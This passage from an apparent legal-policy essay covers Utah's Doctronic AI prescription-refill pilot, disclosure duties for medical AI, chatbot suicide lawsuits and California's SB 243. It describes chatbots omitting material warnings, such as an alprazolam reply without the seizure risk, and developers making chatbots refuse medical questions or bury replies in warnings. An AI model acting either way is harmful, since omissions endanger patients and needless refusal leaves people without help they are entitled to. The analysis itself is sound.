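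The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, gives an update after roughly three months. A licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between its AI and clinicians as minor to moderate at most. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

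In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and possible interactions, and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Bressman (2026) also urged caution in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* and called the state's approach a flawed playbook.

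The following month, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the AI should need access to patients' existing health records. It compared this ideal with the information doctors routinely have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is sensible because a busy doctor may also approve a refill without seeing the patient. But a doctor's poor information doesn't make the AI's information adequate, since neither can warn a patient about an interaction with a drug they don't know the patient takes.

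### Disclosure by the AI and disclosure about the AI

Utah's list mostly requires disclosure about the AI, such as telling users they are dealing with one. The reasonable patient test mainly concerns what the AI itself must disclose, such as a drug's risks. The chatbot's reply about alprazolam could have begun with "I am an AI" and still left out the risk of seizures.

Courts have said little about whether doctors must disclose that they used AI. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the law professor I. Glenn Cohen concluded that US doctors would generally not be liable for failing to disclose that AI had helped them form a recommendation. Doctors do not normally list everything that influenced their judgment, such as journal articles or half-remembered lectures. Cohen thought a duty was more plausible if the patient asks, if the system is especially opaque, if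 it plays an outsized role in the decision, or if its purpose is to cut costs. In Doctronic's pilot, the AI would play an outsized role once it could renew prescriptions alone.

Later writers disagree about whether doctors should disclose their use of AI even where the law doesn't require it. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley denies that doctors have a general ethical duty to disclose it, and worries that a notice could help people avoid blame for using AI badly. Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu argued in 2025 that disclosure should depend on the risk of harm and on whether patients could do anything with the information. Their second condition is useful because it distinguishes a notice at the bottom of a test result, which gives patients little to act on, from one offered beforehand, which might let them ask for a human.

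Some states have meanwhile passed their own laws. Since 2025, California has required health facilities to label AI-written messages about a patient's health unless a licensed provider has reviewed them. Since January 2026, Texas has required health providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care. Compliance with these laws is easy to check, but a correctly labeled message can still be incomplete.

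Sometimes the use of AI is itself a material fact. Debevoise cites an SEC case against BlueCrest Capital, which had not told clients that an algorithm managed much of their money and performed worse than the firm's human traders. Investors would care about the worse performance, and a general notice that the firm used an algorithm would not have revealed it. Law360 doubts that saying a firm "may use AI" is enough when AI plays a material role.

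Medical research offers a way to combine the two kinds of disclosure. Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting research consent*, worry that a model discussing a study with a volunteer might omit something important because the subject never comes up. They propose placing the conversation inside a system that states every required fact at least once and lets the volunteer ask the model to elaborate. Researchers would remain accountable for the whole process. This would work for a single study with an approved information sheet, but a general chatbot has no such sheet for most questions.

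### Lawsuits and statutes about chatbot omissions

No court appears to have held a developer liable merely because accurate advice from a general chatbot left out a material fact. The closest lawsuits concern suicides. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death. They allege, among other claims, that OpenAI failed to warn users about the dangers of ChatGPT. That claim concerns a missing warning about the product rather than a fact missing from its advice.

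A federal trial court in Florida came closer to the distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, another case about a teenager's suicide. In May 2025 it allowed most of the mother's claims to proceed, treating the chatbot app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions within it. The missing seizure warning could be seen as a defect in a design that fails to show warnings or as a gap in what the reply expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

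The clearest statutory example is California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026 and covers "companion" chatbots, which people use for company. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it must include referring them to a crisis service. A user injured by a violation can sue. New York has had a similar requirement since November 2025. Both legislatures avoided having to define materiality by specifying one situation and one fact the user must be told, much as the Texas panel does for surgery.

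### Should general chatbots have professional duties?

The best argument for extending professional duties is that users may depend on a chatbot as patients depend on a doctor. Caspi and colleagues point out that many people who ask AI about investments are probably unsophisticated and may have no other adviser. They also doubt that a disclaimer can do much to counter advice that sounds personal and persuasive. It is also odd that a duty applies when a model gives advice through a broker's app, but perhaps not when the same model gives the same advice to the user directly.

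One objection is that a chatbot cannot examine anyone. Drug Topics (2026) notes that Doctronic's AI cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, whereas a pharmacist can. This matters a great deal when deciding whether to renew the drug but less for disclosure, because the chatbot needed no examination to warn that stopping alprazolam suddenly is dangerous. The law could also limit the duty to information the chatbot has or could get by asking, as *Montgomery* does for doctors.

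Liability might also lead developers to make their chatbots answer defensively, by adding twenty warnings to every reply or refusing medical questions. Refusing could be worse than answering imperfectly, as with the man in *IatroBench* who had ten days of pills left and no doctor. A law could reduce the incentive for defensive answers by giving no credit for generic warnings and by protecting developers who follow an approved list, although the list would then need regular pruning.

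Free speech is a harder problem in the United States, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court sided with pregnancy centres that objected to giving notices required by California. The Court distinguished these notices from informed consent rules, which are tied to a medical procedure. A general chatbot does not perform procedures, so its developer could argue that the same reasoning protects it. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but other courts may disagree.

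Courts are more willing to uphold required commercial disclosures when they are factual and uncontroversial. A law requiring a seizure warning in answers about stopping alprazolam would therefore have a good chance of being upheld. A duty to volunteer every material fact on every subject would be much harder to defend, because developers could not know in advance what they had to say.
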